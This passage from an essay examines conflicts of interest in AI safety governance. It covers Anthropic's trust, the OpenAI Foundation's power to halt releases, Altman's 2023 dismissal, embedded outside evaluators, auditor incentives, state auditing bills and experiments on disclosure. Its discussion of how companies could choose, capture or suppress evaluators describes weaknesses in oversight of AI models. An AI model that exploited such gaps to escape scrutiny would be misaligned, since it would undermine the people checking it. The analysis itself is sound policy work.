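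Some people the trust relies on have financial interests of their own. It appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board in April 2026, and he and Christopher Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Both hold Anthropic shares or rights to them, worth millions of dollars. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. These sums are tiny compared with the founders' fortunes, but the rule against trustees having financial interests doesn't apply to the directors they elect.

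### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's overseers have more direct power over releases and a much larger financial interest. Since October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the commercial company, with the power to appoint and remove all its directors. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

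| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest in the company | None | Owns 26% |
| Power over the company's directors | Elects three of seven and nominates a fourth | Appoints and removes all of them |
| Power to halt a release | Only through the directors | Direct, through its safety committee |

The foundation's directors don't personally own its 26% stake in the company, but the money the foundation can spend on good causes depends on the stake's value. At a company valuation of $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $260 billion. If halting a release lowered the company's value by 5%, the foundation would have $13 billion less for charity. A director with no shares and no wish for personal wealth could still find that hard to accept, much as a generous founder could.

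Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so they supervise a business they help to run. If they removed the company's directors, they would be removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the agreement gave stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants.

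OpenAI has kept its most important safety post separate from the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. Christiano, a former member of Anthropic's trust, also brings the expertise that Mowshowitz found lacking in that trust. His having served at both companies suggests that few people combine knowledge of AI risk with independence from the developers.

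A committee can have the right to halt a release and never use it. Aprill pointed out that companies don't have to disclose much about how their governance works, so outsiders may not learn of a halt that the committee considered and rejected. The committee also needs to hear about a problem before it can act, and the staff who know most about a model report to the chief executive, who decides whether to release it unless the committee steps in.

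### Altman's dismissal in 2023

OpenAI's board had great formal power in 2023. Its directors had no legal duty to increase profits, and of those who voted to dismiss Altman, only Sutskever was known to hold shares. On 17 November they removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but four days later he was set to return.

The people who brought Altman back had a great deal of money at stake. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned valuable equity. The dismissal had threatened a company worth more than $80 billion. Two of the three outside directors who had voted against him resigned.

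The episode is good evidence that a board can lose a dispute even when it has full legal authority to decide it. An AI company's value depends heavily on its researchers, who can leave together and find work within days. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive may be left in control of a company with no staff. Removing directors' equity does not reduce this threat, because the threat comes from equity held by other people.

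The dispute is weaker evidence about safety judgements, because safety doesn't seem to have caused it. Stokel-Walker notes that a later independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the board. Nobody was asking the board to defend a finding that a particular model was dangerous. Staff might have been more willing to accept a financial loss over a specific, frightening test result than over a vague complaint about candour. They could also have supported Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had treated him unfairly. Nobody can tell how many would have supported him if they had owned no shares.

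Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the founders didn't want their company to fall apart, but that she could see the same thing happening there.

In one respect, Anthropic's overseers would now be weaker than OpenAI's were. Anthropic's employees held an average of roughly $44 million each in equity at the offer price. The trust's directors would need the seventh director's support to dismiss Amodei, and he and the other founders would still control the shareholders' vote. The trust does have an advantage over OpenAI's old board, because its trustees don't sit on the board that would dismiss him. They could keep their positions and elect new directors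 if the first ones gave in.

### Letting outsiders assess the model

An outside assessor has no career at the company to lose. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its models and records. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept them too. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. An evaluator could therefore report a danger without obliging the company to stop.

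A company has more difficulty showing outside evaluators only its best evidence when they work inside the company. METR had read both Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed and the public one, so it could compare them. An evaluator who sees early drafts and talks to junior staff may also learn of a problem before anyone has decided how to describe it. But working this closely can also make evaluators loyal to the company, because they may make friends with the people they assess or hope to be hired later. A rule against taking a job there for a year or two afterwards would reduce the influence of job prospects but not of friendship.

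What the public learns from outside evaluations depends on who can publish the findings. Suppose outside evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find serious problems in 20. If the companies allow all 80 favourable reports to appear but block half of the unfavourable ones, the public sees 90 reports, of which only 10 (11%) describe a serious problem. If every assessment were registered before it began, as medical journals require for drug trials, readers would know that ten reports were missing and could suspect that those reports described serious problems.

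Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, such as instructions that would help an attacker or a competitor. An evaluator could keep those details secret and still be free to publish its conclusion. If the company can also remove the conclusion, the evaluator is closer to a private consultant.

A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace one who gives bad news, which is the problem the Gujarat trial tried to solve. AI companies could easily afford a common fund like the one that paid auditors in the trial. A contribution of $100 million a year would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

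Assigning evaluators at random would be harder to copy, because few organisations have the skill and security to test the most capable models. It could still help with only three or four evaluators, because an evaluator gains nothing by pleasing the current company if a lottery decides who does the next assessment. Companies would then have a reason to try to keep the strictest evaluators out of the lottery, so someone other than the companies would have to decide who qualifies.

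Repeat tests would be easier in one way for AI models than for factories in Gujarat, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model, while a factory's smoke has gone by the time an engineer arrives. A second evaluator could run the same test on the copy months later and get comparable results, provided the company had also kept the safeguards and settings the first evaluator used. Repeat tests would work for checking whether a model can break into a computer, but would help much less with checking a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

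State legislators have also turned to outside auditors, through SB 315 in Illinois and SB 813 and AB 1405 in California. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let California's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw approval from any body that lost its independence from the industry. A certified developer would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by its model. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

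A state that approves or enrols auditors can exclude those who are obviously dishonest or conflicted, but a similar power over auditors' licences did little to prevent false reports in Gujarat. The 2025 California bills did not assign auditors at random or pay them from a common fund. If a developer can choose between several approved bodies, each has a reason to be a little more lenient than the others, as rating agencies may have been once bond issuers paid them. The legal protection in SB 813 would have strengthened this incentive, because developers would have valued a certificate even if customers didn't believe it.

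An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies needs other funding. METR relies on donations, and Anthropic's founders and staff, many of whom care about AI safety, may become some of the largest donors to the field. An evaluator hoping for their donations might hesitate to criticise Anthropic. Donors could reduce this problem by giving an evaluator ten years of funding at once, in cash, with no power to take it back. The evaluator could then publish an unwelcome report without risking next year's salaries.

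### Whether disclosure helps

The easiest arrangement is to let people keep their financial interests but disclose them publicly, so that readers can decide how much to discount what those people say. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), with surprising results.

Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Only some of the participants whose advisers gained from a high estimate knew about that incentive.

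| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Rewards high estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Rewards high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest made their advice about $4 higher. Participants who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $3 for those who didn't, but this was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They ended up with worse estimates and less money, while their advisers earned more.

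Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons why disclosure made advisers more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice. They may also feel that exaggeration is more acceptable because listeners who have been warned can look after themselves. The second explanation fits a company that has warned investors about catastrophe in its prospectus and then feels freer to reassure the public.

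In later experiments, disclosure worked better under certain conditions. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) let people punish a biased adviser at some cost to themselves, and found that disclosure combined with this threat made advice less biased. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and gave better advice as a result. Disclosure therefore seems most useful when advisers can still give up the interest rather than only announce it.

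Listeners may also feel unable to act on what they learn. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. A new employee at an AI company may similarly find it awkward to tell a founder with $29 billion in shares that money could be affecting his judgement.

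These experiments lasted minutes and involved small sums, and the advisers could exaggerate with little fear of being found out. But AI companies publish their claims for critics, journalists and competitors to examine, so disclosure could make them more careful. Outsiders have already learned about the founders' holdings and the limits on the trust's power from Anthropic's prospectus.

A reader who knows the size of a stake still can't tell how much to discount a safety judgement. It would be more useful to know how often the company's past assessments were wrong, and in which direction. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, is a small step towards providing that record. Anthropic assesses its progress towards its charter in five areas, and the trust adds a commentary. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take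 that on faith". But the company wrote the assessment itself, and public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. A table comparing the company's past predictions about its models with the later results would give readers more to check.

### What independence costs

Shares also give engineers a reason to make their company's products useful and reliable. Some people in the discussion of Scholl's proposal would have preferred all technical staff to give up equity, not only risk assessors. Replacing the yearly equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees with cash, at $600,000 each, would cost about $3.2 billion, or 9% of the $35 billion the company earned in the year to September 2026. Anthropic could pay that, but it might lose people to rivals that still offered a chance of great wealth.

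An assessor with nothing to gain from a release can be too cautious. If people blame the assessor for every missed danger but never notice needless delays, refusing approval is safer for the assessor's career. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed medical model, for example, have no easy way to complain. Recording false alarms as well as missed dangers could reduce this bias, though it is seldom possible to tell whether an alarm was false if the company never released the model.

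Independent judges may also know less about the model. The people who built it know where its tests are weak and which results looked strange, and a trustee or visiting evaluator may never think to ask about either. Giving the decision to someone who knows less could let dangerous models through more often, even if that person is perfectly impartial.

A company can avoid that loss by using the outsider as an additional check. In a hypothetical example, an insider with shares catches 80% of unsafe models and a less expert outsider catches 60%. If their mistakes are independent and either of them can stop a release, together they catch 92%. They also delay more safe models. If each wrongly flags 10% of safe models, together they flag 19%. But an outsider who only reads the company's own test results is likely to miss the same dangers as the insider. If the outsider catches only unsafe models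 that the insider would also catch, the pair still catches 80%.
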